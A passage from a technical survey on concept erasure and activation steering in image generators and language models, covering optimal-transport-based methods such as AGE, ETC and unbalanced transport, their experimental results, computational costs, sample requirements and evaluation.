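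Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how erasing one concept affects others. The "targets" are the concepts that replace the erased ones. They sorted 25 classes from the ImageNet photo collection into five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group had a central concept and four related concepts. They chose the related concepts by running a classifier on 500 generated pictures of the central one. For "English springer", the classifier's ten best guesses included "Clumber spaniel" for 315 pictures and "Border collie" for 39.

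They then erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion, generated 500 pictures of each of the 25 concepts, and counted how often a classifier's top five guesses included the right one. After they replaced "English springer" with the empty prompt, the classifier didn't find the breed in any picture. It also recognized the other four dogs clearly less often, while its results for most unrelated concepts hardly changed. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the unedited model already drew poorly and which got worse after every erasure.

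The other groups showed the same local pattern. The effects were asymmetric, as they were for gender and profession in BERT. Erasing Taylor Swift or Van Gogh's style, which are unrelated to all five groups, did little harm except to the two weak concepts.

Next, Bui and colleagues kept the target fixed and tried seven references. A synonym damaged other concepts least but also erased the target least. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A general term, such as "dog" for "English springer", still harmed concepts related to the target and erased some targets less completely. In all five groups, the best reference was a closely related concept that wasn't a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

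Bui and colleagues consider the classifier's five best guesses because classifiers easily confuse dog breeds, but this score may hide some damage between similar breeds. If an edit makes English setters look more like Clumber spaniels, the classifier may still include "English setter" in its five guesses.

They turned the finding into a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for a reference during training. For each target, it looks for the reference that makes the following loss as large as possible, while training the network to make it small:

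$$|\epsilon'(c_e) - \epsilon(c_r)|^2 + \lambda\,|\epsilon'(c_r) - \epsilon(c_r)|^2.$$

The first term discourages synonyms, because the model already gives similar outputs for a concept and its synonym. The second favours the concepts that the edit has changed most, which tend to be related to the target. The search can blend several concepts, but it covers only the 100 whose text embeddings are closest to the target's, because the first term alone would favour distant concepts.

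Bui and colleagues compared methods on ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. They erased five at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, kept the other five, and repeated this for four different splits. The table shows how often the classifier left an erased class out of its top five predictions, and how often it recognised a retained one.

| Method | Erased classes missing from top five | Retained classes in top five | Retained classes as top guess |
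|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 97.6% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% | 23.4% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% | 47.4% |
| AP | 96.1% | 79.9% | 55.2% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 73.6% |

AGE erased slightly less than the other methods but preserved much more. Its advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it kept 83% of the retained classes in the top five, compared with 75% for ESD, an older method, and 98% without an edit. The ten classes include a fish, a church, a chain saw and a golf ball, so this test is weak evidence about close neighbours. The older methods did heavy damage even to classes this different, which suggests that damage may spread further when an editor erases several concepts together.

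### Modelling a concept from thousands of sentences

*Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined a related but distinct reference with optimal transport. Its method, ETC, represents each concept as a distribution of text embeddings. ETC inserts a name such as "Chris Evans" into 2,582 sentence templates written by ChatGPT, runs the sentences through CLIP's text encoder, and keeps the embedding of the name's last token. The encoder processes text from left to right, so this embedding reflects only the name and the words before it.

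These embeddings have at least 768 coordinates. ETC uses principal component analysis to keep only the 32 directions in which a concept's embeddings vary most. A covariance matrix then has 528 distinct entries, so it is far easier to estimate than one for full activations.

ETC fits a mixture of four Student's t distributions to the reduced embeddings:

$$P_c(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \pi_{c,i}\; t(z \mid \mu_{c,i}, \Sigma_{c,i}, \nu).$$

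Each component has a weight $\pi_{c,i}$, a centre $\mu_{c,i}$ and a matrix $\Sigma_{c,i}$ that sets its shape. The number of degrees of freedom, $\nu$, controls how heavy the tails are, and ETC makes them very heavy by setting $\nu$ to 2. CHaRS also models a concept as several clusters, but ETC uses its mixture to choose which embeddings to move and which to hold fixed during training as well. It draws the embeddings to move from the region that holds 90% of each component's mass, and the fixed ones, called anchors, from outside that region. The editor therefore doesn't need to supply the list of concepts to preserve that CARE requires.

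The heavy tails matter because a 32-dimensional Gaussian yields very few samples much further from its center than the median point. The shell between its 90% and 95% contours is only 1.17 to 1.21 times as far out as the median point, compared with 2.6 to 3.7 times for a t distribution with two degrees of freedom. When Seo and colleagues generated images from both kinds of shell for "Emma Watson", the Gaussian samples still clearly showed her, while the t samples did so much less. Anchors that still represent the target would train the model to keep it.

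ETC chooses a reference by going through candidates from the most to the least similar to the target. It skips those with a cosine similarity to the target above 0.3 and takes the first remaining candidate, along with the two candidates most similar to that candidate. If the three concepts' embeddings vary too much, it moves on to the next candidate. For "Chris Evans", one published example uses Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth.

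ETC merges the three distributions with equal weight into a reference distribution $P_r$. It then looks for the affine map that brings the target distribution $P_e$ closest to it:

$$\min_{A,b}\; W_2\big((z \mapsto Az + b)_\sharp P_e,\; P_r\big).$$

The full formula also converts between the principal directions of the two concepts. After applying the map, ETC rescales each embedding to its original length, because an average of embeddings that point in different directions is shorter than the embeddings.

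Seo and colleagues call this affine optimal transport, but the objective measures only how closely the result matches the reference, not how far the embeddings move. Between two Gaussians, the Gaussian optimal map would therefore score no better than a map that needlessly rotates the cloud. The choice of $\nu = 2$ also gives a distribution with infinite variance, so the 2-Wasserstein distance in the objective can be infinite. Calculating the distance from finite samples avoids this problem because their variance is always finite.

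The last step is to train a module $M$ that makes the edit inside the generator. It adds a correction $M(f)$ to each text embedding $f$ before the projection $W$. If $f_e$ is a target embedding, $f_r$ its mapped version and $f_a$ an anchor, the loss is

$$|W(f_e + M(f_e)) - Wf_r|^2 + \lambda\,|W(f_a + M(f_a)) - Wf_a|^2.$$

The first term moves the target and the second keeps the anchors in place. Together they have the same form as a transport objective that penalizes moving retained examples, except that the retained examples here come from the outer part of the target's own distribution. $M$ is a mixture of experts: it contains several small networks and a router that selects which of them process each embedding.

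Anyone with the model's files could delete an added module. To prevent this, ETC adds noise to $W$, mostly along the target's principal directions, and retrains $M$ to compensate. In a test on celebrities that the model should still have been able to draw, a face recogniser identified only 7% after the noise was added, but 89% after retraining. With unstructured noise, retraining raised the figure to only 79%.

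### Why the map is affine

An unrestricted map could reproduce the reference distribution exactly, but that distribution consists of three famous people. When Seo and colleagues mapped "Chris Evans" this way, each image resembled one of the three. The affine map gave a face with new features. They consider this safer, and add that an affine map is easier for the module to learn.

For example, suppose the target's embeddings form a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction, and the three reference concepts are single points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 6 from the triangle's centre. The optimal unrestricted map cuts the cloud into three equal wedges and sends each wedge to a corner, so every edited embedding represents one of the three people exactly.

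An affine map can't split the cloud into separate clusters. The best one centres the cloud on the triangle and stretches it by a factor of about 3.1. Only about 10% of the edited embeddings then land within a distance of 2 from a corner, and most of the others lie somewhere between the three actors. This failure to match the reference is an advantage here, but nothing in the objective prevents a point between three actors from resembling a fourth.

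The accuracy tests don't show any benefit from using three people as reference concepts instead of one. When Seo and colleagues erased 50 celebrities, a face recogniser identified the erased people in 0.24% of images with either number. It recognised retained celebrities in 89.6% of images with one reference concept, slightly more than the 89.4% with three. With ten, it identified the erased people in 3.9% of images. The argument for using three is therefore anonymity, which these scores don't measure.

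### The test on 2,072 concepts

In their largest experiment, Seo and colleagues erased 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. The total of 2,072 matches their project page, although one passage in the paper says 2,079. They kept another 325 celebrities, 430 styles and 279 characters to measure unintended damage.

Automatic tools are unreliable for styles and characters, so Seo and colleagues asked 203 people to judge 40 images each, which gave 8,120 responses. Each participant saw an image from the original model beside one from an edited model and answered two questions: whether the edited image still had the concept, and whether its quality had survived. The share of "yes" answers to the first question is the concept retention score. It should be low for targets, $R_e$, and high for retained concepts, $R_k$. To combine the two, the study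 uses the harmonic mean

$$H_0 = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-R_e} + \dfrac{1}{R_k}}.$$

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a method can't score well by leaving everything alone or by ruining every image. If a method treats targets and retained concepts alike, so that $R_e = R_k$, the score can't exceed 0.5.

Each cell below gives the retention score for targets, then the one for retained concepts, then $H_0$.

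| Method | Celebrities | Artistic styles | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 88%; 90%; 0.21 | 83%; 87%; 0.28 | 85%; 84%; 0.26 |
| UCE | 20%; 28%; 0.41 | 25%; 24%; 0.36 | 21%; 14%; 0.24 |
| SPEED | 22%; 22%; 0.34 | 14%; 19%; 0.32 | 10%; 13%; 0.22 |
| MACE | 40%; 47%; 0.53 | 31%; 32%; 0.43 | 16%; 16%; 0.27 |
| CPE | 16%; 54%; 0.66 | 22%; 60%; 0.68 | 12%; 43%; 0.58 |
| ETC | 10%; 69%; 0.78 | 13%; 72%; 0.79 | 13%; 72%; 0.79 |

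ETC has the best balance between erasing and keeping concepts in every domain. Most of the older methods were barely selective at this scale. MACE, for instance, removed characters it should have kept as often as those it should have erased. If the responses were spread evenly, each percentage is based on about 225 responses and has a margin of error of around 6 points. ETC's lead over CPE on retained concepts is larger than this margin in all three domains.

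ETC still did considerable damage. Participants didn't recognise the concept in about three out of ten images of retained concepts. Some of these images would have failed with the unedited model too. The study didn't rate that model separately, but SAFREE is a rough baseline because it left most images unchanged. On these scores, ETC's retention was 12 to 21 points below SAFREE's, although Seo and colleagues say that ETC matches or exceeds SAFREE on retained concepts.

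Editing barely affected image quality or agreement with the caption for ordinary scenes, tested with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The losses among celebrities, styles and characters fit Bui and colleagues' finding that erasure mainly harms related concepts.

Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images, also rated the same set of images. It detected the retained concept in 96% of ETC's celebrity images, 87% of its style images and 89% of its character images. These figures are 15 to 27 points higher than those from human raters.

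Seo and colleagues also erased 515 concepts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer model, and collected 6,120 responses from 153 people. ETC again did much better than SAFREE and SPEED, the only other methods tested there. Its retention scores were 12% to 28% for targets and 69% to 74% for retained concepts. The reported $H_0$ for styles, 0.616, must be a mistake, because the two scores it is calculated from give 0.73.

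The gap between methods nearly disappears at a smaller scale. When Seo and colleagues erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the face recogniser identified 0.24% of targets with ETC and 0.37% with CPE, down from 91.4% before editing. It recognised 89.4% of retained celebrities with ETC and 88.3% with CPE, compared with 90.9% before editing.

They used this smaller test to examine each part of ETC. The generic references in the table are phrases such as "a person".

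| Model of the concept | Reference | Targets recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding per name | Generic phrase | 0.64% | 85.8% |
| Gaussian mixture | Generic phrase | 6.72% | 86.7% |
| Gaussian mixture | Three concepts, affine map | 8.96% | 89.5% |
| t mixture | Generic phrase | 0.17% | 86.5% |
| t mixture | Three concepts, affine map | 0.24% | 89.4% |

Replacing the generic phrase with three related concepts raised accuracy on retained celebrities by about 3 points with either kind of mixture. This agrees with Bui and colleagues' advice against general terms. The t mixture improved erasure rather than retention, probably because its anchors were less likely to show the target. The table doesn't isolate the effect of transport, because the reference and the map changed together.

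### Boundary anchors and real neighbours

ETC assumes that the outer part of the target's distribution can represent nearby concepts. This may not hold, because the 32 principal directions describe how the embedding of "Chris Evans" varies from one sentence to another. Features that distinguish him from Chris Hemsworth in every sentence vary little across the templates, so principal component analysis may discard them.

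Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for the context of the sentence and one for the person's identity. The target's embeddings spread widely along the first coordinate but all have the value 0 on the second, where a neighbour's embeddings have the value 1. A distribution fitted to the target then extends only along the first coordinate. Its outer region represents the same person in unusual contexts, and no anchor lies near the neighbour. Training holds the edit to zero at the anchors, but the edit's effect on the neighbour depends on how the module generalises.

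Real embeddings aren't so neatly separated, and in the images of "Emma Watson", her identity fades towards the edges. But an embedding that no longer represents her doesn't necessarily represent someone who looks like her.

Seo and colleagues compared several kinds of anchors when erasing the 50 celebrities.

| Anchors | Targets recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Similar concepts | 0.64% | 89.5% |
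| The reference concepts | 0.24% | 89.0% |
| Random noise | 0.24% | 88.1% |
| Outskirts of the target | 1.12% | 88.5% |
| Outskirts and random noise | 0.24% | 89.4% |

The outskirts alone did worse than similar concepts on both measures. Images of artistic styles and everyday scenes also drifted further from the originals than they did when the outskirts were combined with noise. The noise probably helps because it covers directions in which the target's embeddings don't vary. ETC's combination of the two preserved celebrities about as well as real similar concepts did, and it doesn't require a list of similar concepts.

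However, the comparison is too coarse to show that the outskirts protect neighbouring concepts. The best and worst figures for retained celebrities differ by only 1.4 points, and each has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. The 100 retained celebrities also weren't chosen for their resemblance to the 50 targets.

Moving the boundary gives better evidence that it matters. When Seo and colleagues enlarged the erased region from 90% to 99.9% of the target's mass, recognition of retained celebrities fell from 89.4% to 82.5%. Shrinking it to 70% left retained celebrities about as recognisable as at 90%, but the recogniser identified 2.3% of the targets. Erasing too far out therefore makes other people harder to recognise, even if the outskirts don't correspond to any particular neighbour.

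The larger experiment included some close neighbours. It erased Baloo and Bagheera but kept King Louie, also from *The Jungle Book*, and it erased Wreck-It Ralph but kept Fix-It Felix from the same film. However, Seo and colleagues report only averages for each domain. Scores grouped by each retained concept's similarity to its nearest target would measure the effect on close neighbours more directly. Benchmarks such as EraseBench and EMMA deliberately test similar concepts.

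### Redistributing images in one-step generators

Newer generators can turn noise into an image in a single pass, which leaves no intermediate denoising steps to edit. In March 2026, Choi, An and colleagues proposed a method for these models in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*. It applies transport to the distribution of finished images instead of to embeddings or activations.

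Ordinary transport can't remove a class in this setting. If the reference distribution is the generator's original output and 10% of that output shows frogs, matching it exactly requires 10% frogs. Unbalanced optimal transport replaces the requirement to match exactly with a penalty. It looks for the coupling $\pi$ that minimises

$$\int c(x,y)\, d\pi(x,y) + D(\pi_0 \mid \mu) + D(\pi_1 \mid \nu).$$

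Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the coupling's source and destination distributions, and $D$ measures how far they are from the intended ones, $\mu$ and $\nu$. Choi and colleagues use the original generator's output for both $\mu$ and $\nu$, so training doesn't need the photographs the generator was first trained on.

The cost $c$ makes frogs expensive. The method averages the features of 512 photographs of frogs, as computed by a separate vision network, and treats any image within a cosine distance $m$ of that average as forbidden. If $G_0(z)$ and $G(z)$ are the original and edited generators' images for the same noise $z$, and $d$ is the new image's distance from the frog average, the cost is

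$$c = \begin{cases} \lambda\,(m - d) & \text{if } d < m, \\ \tau\,|G_0(z) - G(z)|^2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line pushes images out of the forbidden region, and the second discourages unnecessary changes elsewhere. This objective explicitly includes the images the edit should preserve, whereas Monge's problem does not.

As a simplified example, suppose a generator draws ten classes equally often, and the cost is 3 for producing a frog and zero for moving images between classes. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty $D$, which Choi and colleagues use, the best distribution multiplies the share of frogs by $e^{-3}$ and then rescales all the shares to add up to 1. Frogs fall from 10% to about 0.55%, and each other class rises to about 11.05%. A finite cost never removes frogs entirely, because the penalty for departing from $\nu$ rises too steeply as their share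 approaches zero.

Choi and colleagues erased automobiles, frogs and ships, one class at a time, from two one-step generators trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how much less often the erased class appeared. They also used FID (lower is better) to compare generated images of the other nine classes with real photographs. The table gives averages over the three erased classes.

| Method | CTM generator | MeanFlow generator |
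|---|---|---|
| None | 0%; 4.6 | 0%; 8.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 74%; 147.0 | 80%; 70.7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 73%; 51.6 | 81%; 41.5 |
| SalUn | 61%; 42.0 | 76%; 32.7 |
| Unbalanced transport | 86%; 7.0 | 92%; 19.5 |

Unbalanced transport had the best averages, but three other methods removed more automobiles from both generators, and SalUn preserved MeanFlow's other classes better when the target was ships. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because Choi and colleagues had to adapt the other methods, which were made for generators that work in many steps. All the tests used finished images, so they can't show whether the edited networks still represent frogs internally.

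In an ImageNet test of neighbouring concepts, Choi and colleagues erased "goldfish" from a MeanFlow generator and measured image quality on 36 other aquatic classes. They restricted training to goldfish and those classes so that the probability of drawing a goldfish would shift to related images. Goldfish appeared 85% less often, but image quality in the other aquatic classes worsened noticeably, with FID rising from 11.6 to 20.2. Gradient ascent did more damage, raising FID to 79.9.

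The size of the forbidden region mattered here too. When Choi and colleagues erased ships from the CTM generator, a distance of $m = 0.34$ worked best. At 0.30 or below, the region missed some ships, and at 0.40 or above, it extended into neighbouring classes and degraded their images.

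## What the methods cost to fit and to run

Subtracting one average from another takes well under a second, whereas preparing and training ETC to replace 2,072 concepts took several hours on a graphics card. The table compares the main kinds of edit. Here $n$ is the number of examples on each side, $d$ the number of coordinates in an activation and $K$ the number of clusters. The formulas are approximate, and the numbers in brackets assume $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 4{,}096$, $K = 32$ and four bytes per number. The memory column leaves out the examples, which take up 164 MB per side.

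| Method | Work to fit | Memory | Work per token | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | $nd$ | $d$ (16 KB) | $d$ (4,096) | Hundreds |
| One line per coordinate | $d\,n\log n$ | $2d$ (33 KB) | $d$ (4,096) | Hundreds |
| Gaussian optimal map | $nd^2 + d^3$ | $d^2$ (67 MB) | $d^2$ (16.8 million) | Several times $d$, unless regularised |
| Exact discrete transport | $n^2d + n^3$ | $n^2$ (400 MB) | $nd$ (41 million) | Exponential in $d$ |
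| Sinkhorn on samples | $n^2d$, then $n^2$ per iteration | $n^2$ (400 MB) | $n^2 + 2nd$ per step (182 million) | Depends on the smoothing |
| Sinkhorn on clusters | $nKd$ per k-means round, then $K^2$ per iteration | $2Kd$ (1 MB) | $2Kd$ (262,144) | Hundreds per cluster |
| Trained network | Steps × batch size × parameters | Parameters (300 MB for ETC) | Up to the number of parameters | Thousands per concept in ETC |

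### Where the entries come from

Computing the difference in means only requires adding up vectors. AcT also sorts the values of each coordinate, and sorting $n$ numbers takes about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons. With 10,000 examples, that is about 133,000 comparisons per coordinate, or 544 million per side across all coordinates, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds.

Fitting the Gaussian optimal map requires a covariance matrix for each side. Every example contributes to every entry, so computing each matrix takes $nd^2$ multiplications, or 168 billion. The matrix roots and inverses then take a multiple of $d^3$ (69 billion) multiplications. An editor with few examples can avoid most of this work. One hundred examples on each side vary in at most 198 directions in total, so if the regulariser treats all other directions alike, as SAKE's does, the matrices need only 198 rows. Applying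 the map then takes about 1.6 million multiplications per token instead of 16.8 million.

Exact discrete transport starts with a cost matrix of the distances between all $n^2$ pairs of examples. The Hungarian algorithm, the classic method for one-to-one assignment, then needs up to about $n^3$ operations, or $10^{12}$ for $n = 10{,}000$. It gives destinations only for those examples, so for every token the edit must find a nearby example and apply its displacement to the new activation. Each Sinkhorn iteration reads the whole cost matrix twice, which takes much less computation than an exact solution but doesn't save memory. Clustering shrinks the matrix from 100 million entries to 1,024.

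Collecting the activations often takes more computation than any of these fits. If each side has 10,000 sentences of 30 tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about $4 \times 10^{15}$ multiplications to process them, over a thousand times as many as fitting the Gaussian map. The computation needed for fitting therefore matters less than memory, the number of examples available and the computation that the edit adds to each token.

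Some edits add no work at run time. If an affine edit comes just before a weight matrix $W$, the editor can fold it into the weights:

$$W(Ax + b) = (WA)\,x + Wb.$$

Rodríguez and colleagues point out that AcT's affine maps can be folded into the model's linear layers. But folding requires the same affine map for every input. When AcT removes a concept, it normally edits only values within the range of its examples, so its map is no longer affine and can't be folded. Any gate that depends on the input also prevents folding.

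The Gaussian optimal map is also hard to fold into the weights when it edits the running sum that passes from layer to layer in a transformer, because many later matrices take that sum as input. In Llama 2 7B, a full map has about 17 million entries and a layer has about 202 million weights, so applying the map separately adds roughly 8% to the multiplications in each layer it edits. Maps for all 32 layers would take up 2.1 GB in 32-bit precision.

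### How many examples a map needs

The error in an estimated mean shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples in any number of dimensions. Covariances follow the same rate. But if an editor estimates a Wasserstein distance by matching samples and assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, the error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. (When the two distributions are well separated the rate improves to about $n^{-2/d}$, which is little help in thousands of dimensions.)

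The rate is slow because examples are sparse in high-dimensional space. An optimal matching is accurate only if the examples lie close together, and halving the gaps between them in $d$ dimensions takes about $2^d$ times as many examples. That factor is 65,536 in 16 dimensions and has 1,234 digits in 4,096 dimensions.

The rates alone don't show how large the errors are. Suppose the target and reference clouds are the same Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, so the correct edit moves nothing. The editor knows the target cloud exactly but has to estimate the reference from 10,000 examples. The table shows the root-mean-square distance each edit would move a new activation. A typical activation in this cloud has length 64.

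| Edit | Unwanted movement |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.64 |
| One line per coordinate | 0.78 |
| Gaussian optimal map | 21 |
| Gaussian optimal map, covariance shrunk nine-tenths of the way to the identity | 2.1 |
| Gaussian optimal map in 32 directions chosen beforehand | 0.17 |
| Assignment to one of the examples | At least 87 |

With 10,000 samples and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the estimated mean has an error variance of 1/10,000 in each coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates this adds up to 0.41, so the estimated mean is typically about 0.64 from the true mean. The covariance has far more entries to estimate. The estimated variances along its principal axes range from about 0.13 to 2.69, and the map stretches and squeezes activations to match. Random matrix theory puts the ends of this range near $(1 \pm \sqrt{d/n})^2$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$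 is the number of samples.

Assignment does worst because no example lies near the new activation. The average squared distance to an example is 8,192, and the smallest among the 10,000 examples is still about 7,600. The best match is therefore hardly better than a random one, and the optimal pairing mostly reflects chance, so a more accurate solver wouldn't help. Peyré makes the general point that numerical approximations can't be separated from statistical error.

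With only a thousand examples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The examples vary in at most 999 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 of the 4,096. Real activations usually have their variance concentrated in far fewer directions than this Gaussian does, so the Gaussian example exaggerates the error. It also shows why so many methods simplify the problem before solving it.

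### What dimension reduction can discard

ETC uses principal component analysis to keep 32 directions. This makes covariances easier to estimate and reduces the computation per token to about that of an edit with 32 clusters. But the discarded directions may encode a neighbouring concept.

In the earlier example, lynx and tiger sentences differ by 0.2 in one coordinate, while sentence length spreads activations evenly over a range of 10 in another. If the two animals are equally common, the difference between them accounts for only 0.12% of the variance, so an editor who keeps 99.8% of the variance would still discard it.

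The result depends on how the editor maps the activation back to the full space. Rebuilding it from the retained directions alone makes lynx and tiger identical. Adding the discarded part back unchanged preserves their difference, along with any trace of the target concept in that part. Neither method is safe in general, but adding the discarded part back damages nearby concepts less.

Seo and colleagues varied the number of directions in ETC from 16 to 128 and found almost no effect. When they erased 50 celebrities, a face recogniser identified 0.24% to 0.40% of the erased people and 89.2% to 89.4% of the retained ones. This supports their choice of 32 directions for celebrities in general, but it is weaker evidence for close neighbours, which the test didn't single out.

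Reducing the dimension also makes exact transport practical, so the Gaussian map can be checked against it. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026) compared the two on 4,000 activations in 16 dimensions, though it studied how activations move from one layer to the next, not concept edits. At the exit of Pythia-160m, a small language model, the Gaussian map explained only 39% of the move. The rest of the move still agreed well with exact transport between the remaining clouds ($\rho = 0.83$). If concept clouds differ in similar ways, matching their means and covariances will miss much of the difference even with plenty of examples.

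### The bias from shrinkage, clusters and smoothing

Shrinkage keeps all the directions but makes their estimated variances more alike. It replaces an estimated covariance $S$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\, t\, I,$$

where $t$ is a typical variance and $\alpha$ sets the amount of shrinkage. The result always has an inverse if $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive. In the Gaussian example, setting $\alpha = 0.9$ cuts the unwanted movement from 21 to 2.1, but only because the assumption behind it, equal variance in every direction, happens to be true there.

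Where that assumption is false, shrinkage weakens the edit, most strongly in directions with little variance. Suppose the target has variance 0.01 in one direction and the reference has 0.04, so the correct map stretches activations by a factor of 2. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $t = 1$, shrinkage changes the variances to 0.505 and 0.52, which reduces the stretch to 1.015. A probe using this direction could still tell the clouds apart.

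Shrinkage can also add distortion. If the editor sets $t$ for each cloud to that cloud's average variance, and the reference cloud's average variance is 21% larger, the map stretches activations by 10% in every direction that neither sample covers. There is no evidence for this stretch, and it also moves neighbouring concepts. Using the same $t$ for both clouds avoids it.

Clustering makes the transport problem smaller but leaves fewer examples for estimating each mean. Splitting 10,000 examples into 32 equal clusters leaves about 312 in each. In the Gaussian example, the error in a cluster's mean would be about 3.6, compared with 0.64 for the mean of the whole cloud. *One Vector or Many?* partly compensates by taking up to 16 tokens from each text, for up to 32,000 points from 2,000 texts. But tokens from the same text resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number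 of independent examples.

With a covariance matrix for each cluster, a clustered map could also match the clusters' shapes, but 64 such matrices would take up 4.3 GB per layer. Abdullaev and colleagues left them out because large, noisy covariances make the full mixture map computationally demanding and numerically unstable.

Entropic smoothing, the penalty that makes Sinkhorn iterations possible, reduces the estimation error faster as samples are added. For a fixed strength $\lambda$, the error in the smoothed transport cost shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, although in high dimensions the constant can grow very quickly as $\lambda$ falls. Even an accurate estimate of the smoothed cost differs from the original transport cost because of the penalty.

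A single coordinate shows the blur. If both clouds have mean 0 and variance 1, the correct map leaves every value alone. The smoothed coupling has a correlation $c$ that satisfies

$$2(1 - c^2) = \lambda c,$$

and its barycentric projection sends $x$ to $cx$. With $\lambda = 3$ this gives $c = 1/2$, so the map halves every difference between activations, including any difference that separates two neighbouring concepts.

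Scaling $\lambda$ with the dimension makes the effect much worse. For 4,096 such coordinates, the median squared distance is about 8,192. Setting $\lambda$ to that value gives $c \approx 1/4{,}096$, which moves every activation almost exactly to the reference mean. CHaRS avoids this because it smooths only the plan between cluster centres and adds the resulting shifts to the original activation.

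### Measured times for language models and robots

Dalili and colleagues measured how much time and memory Sinkhorn on samples takes with COBRAS. On an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, fitting 1,311 desired and 1,672 undesired examples took 13 milliseconds with five rounds of updates. With 60,000 synthetic examples on each side, it took 9.6 seconds. At 100,000 per side, the cost matrix alone filled 37.3 GiB and the fit ran out of memory, so memory limited the number of examples before time did.

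The added computation at run time is more of a problem, because COBRAS uses its examples again at every step of every token's edit. The table shows how much it slowed Llama 3.1 8B on the same GPU, along with the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA.

| Examples used | Steps per token | Slowdown | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 32% | 67.5% |
| A quarter of each set | 10 | 30% | 66.5% |
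| A quarter of each set | 2 | 7% | 65.7% |
| The 64 nearest on each side | 10 | 22% | 61.6% |

Using a quarter of the examples cuts the pairwise work by a factor of 16 but hardly speeds up the model, while taking fewer steps speeds it up a lot. This suggests that most of the delay comes from running many small operations in sequence, not from the amount of arithmetic.

In another test, Dalili and colleagues replaced the example weights in the steering step, which depend on the transport plan, with equal weights. The TruthfulQA score fell only from 63.6% to 62.9%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed about the same. Equal weights would remove the $n^2$ term from each step, so the pairwise work may not be worth doing.

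Low-rank Sinkhorn avoids the large matrix by restricting the plan to a product of thin matrices. The computation per iteration grows with $(n+m)r$, where $m$ is the number of reference examples and $r$ is the rank. *DiMaS* (2026) used it to steer a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. The model produces each action in ten steps, and each step needed its own map. With about 3,500 examples per distribution, fitting all ten maps took about 85 minutes.

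That is surprisingly slow, since a full cost matrix for 3,500 examples on each side would need only 49 MB. The problems, solvers and stopping rules differ too much for a direct comparison with COBRAS, but better scaling doesn't guarantee a faster fit at this size. After fitting, classifying the activation and moving it added 0.62 milliseconds per edited step in tests on V100, A100 and H100 GPUs. Even if the classifier triggered an edit at all ten steps, the added time would be about 12% of the 50 milliseconds available for each action.

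### Measured times for image generators

Seo and colleagues fitted ETC on a single A6000 GPU and compared the computing resources it needed with those needed by two other erasure methods, MACE and CPE. Preparation includes building the training data.

| Task | Method | Preparation | Training | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 celebrities | MACE | 1.02 h | 0.93 h | 5.61 s |
| | CPE | 0 h | 6.0 h | 6.45 s |
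| | ETC | 0.73 h | 0.17 h | 5.76 s |
| 2,072 concepts | MACE | 42.2 h | 38.5 h | 5.61 s |
| | CPE | 0 h | 241.7 h | 7.03 s |
| | ETC | 5.58 h | 2.76 h | 6.17 s |

For 2,072 concepts, Seo and colleagues give a total time of 7.37 hours for ETC, although its two stages add up to 8.34. Either figure is far below the 81 hours for MACE and 242 for CPE. MACE and CPE took about 40 times as long for 2,072 concepts as for 50, in line with the increase in the number of concepts, while ETC took only about 9 times as long.

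Some of CPE's extra time probably comes from adversarial training, which makes its erasure harder to circumvent. On a smaller task, erasing explicit images, CPE took 5.46 hours with this training and 0.36 hours without it, while ETC took 0.35 hours. Adding the same kind of training to ETC raised its time to 3.31 hours.

ETC took 10% longer per image than MACE after erasing 2,072 concepts, with a module of 75 million parameters, and under 3% longer after erasing 50 celebrities, with a module of 5.5 million. MACE should run at the original model's speed because it merges its changes into the model's weights. Seo and colleagues nevertheless describe ETC's overhead during generation as virtually nil, because the module runs only at the first denoising step and adds 10.9 billion operations to the model's 678 billion.

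## How edits are evaluated

A full evaluation of an edit needs four checks, because an edit can pass three of them and fail the fourth. The checks are whether the target concept is gone, whether the moved activations match the reference distribution, whether neighbouring concepts are intact, and whether the model is still capable in general.

Published tests rarely cover all four. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) surveyed the measures used in earlier work on image generators. Most papers relied on the CLIP score and FID, while five studies each used a measure that no other study used. Papers also use the same name for different measures. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a lower "erasure success rate" means better erasure, while Bui and colleagues use the term for a rate that rises as erasure improves.

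### Is the target gone?

A probe trained before the edit can fail because the edit moved the information it relied on rather than removing it. The evaluator therefore has to train new probes on edited activations and test them on examples that were not used to fit the edit or train the probes. Nonlinear probes are more informative for edits such as LEACE, which guarantees that linear probes fail on the data used to fit it.

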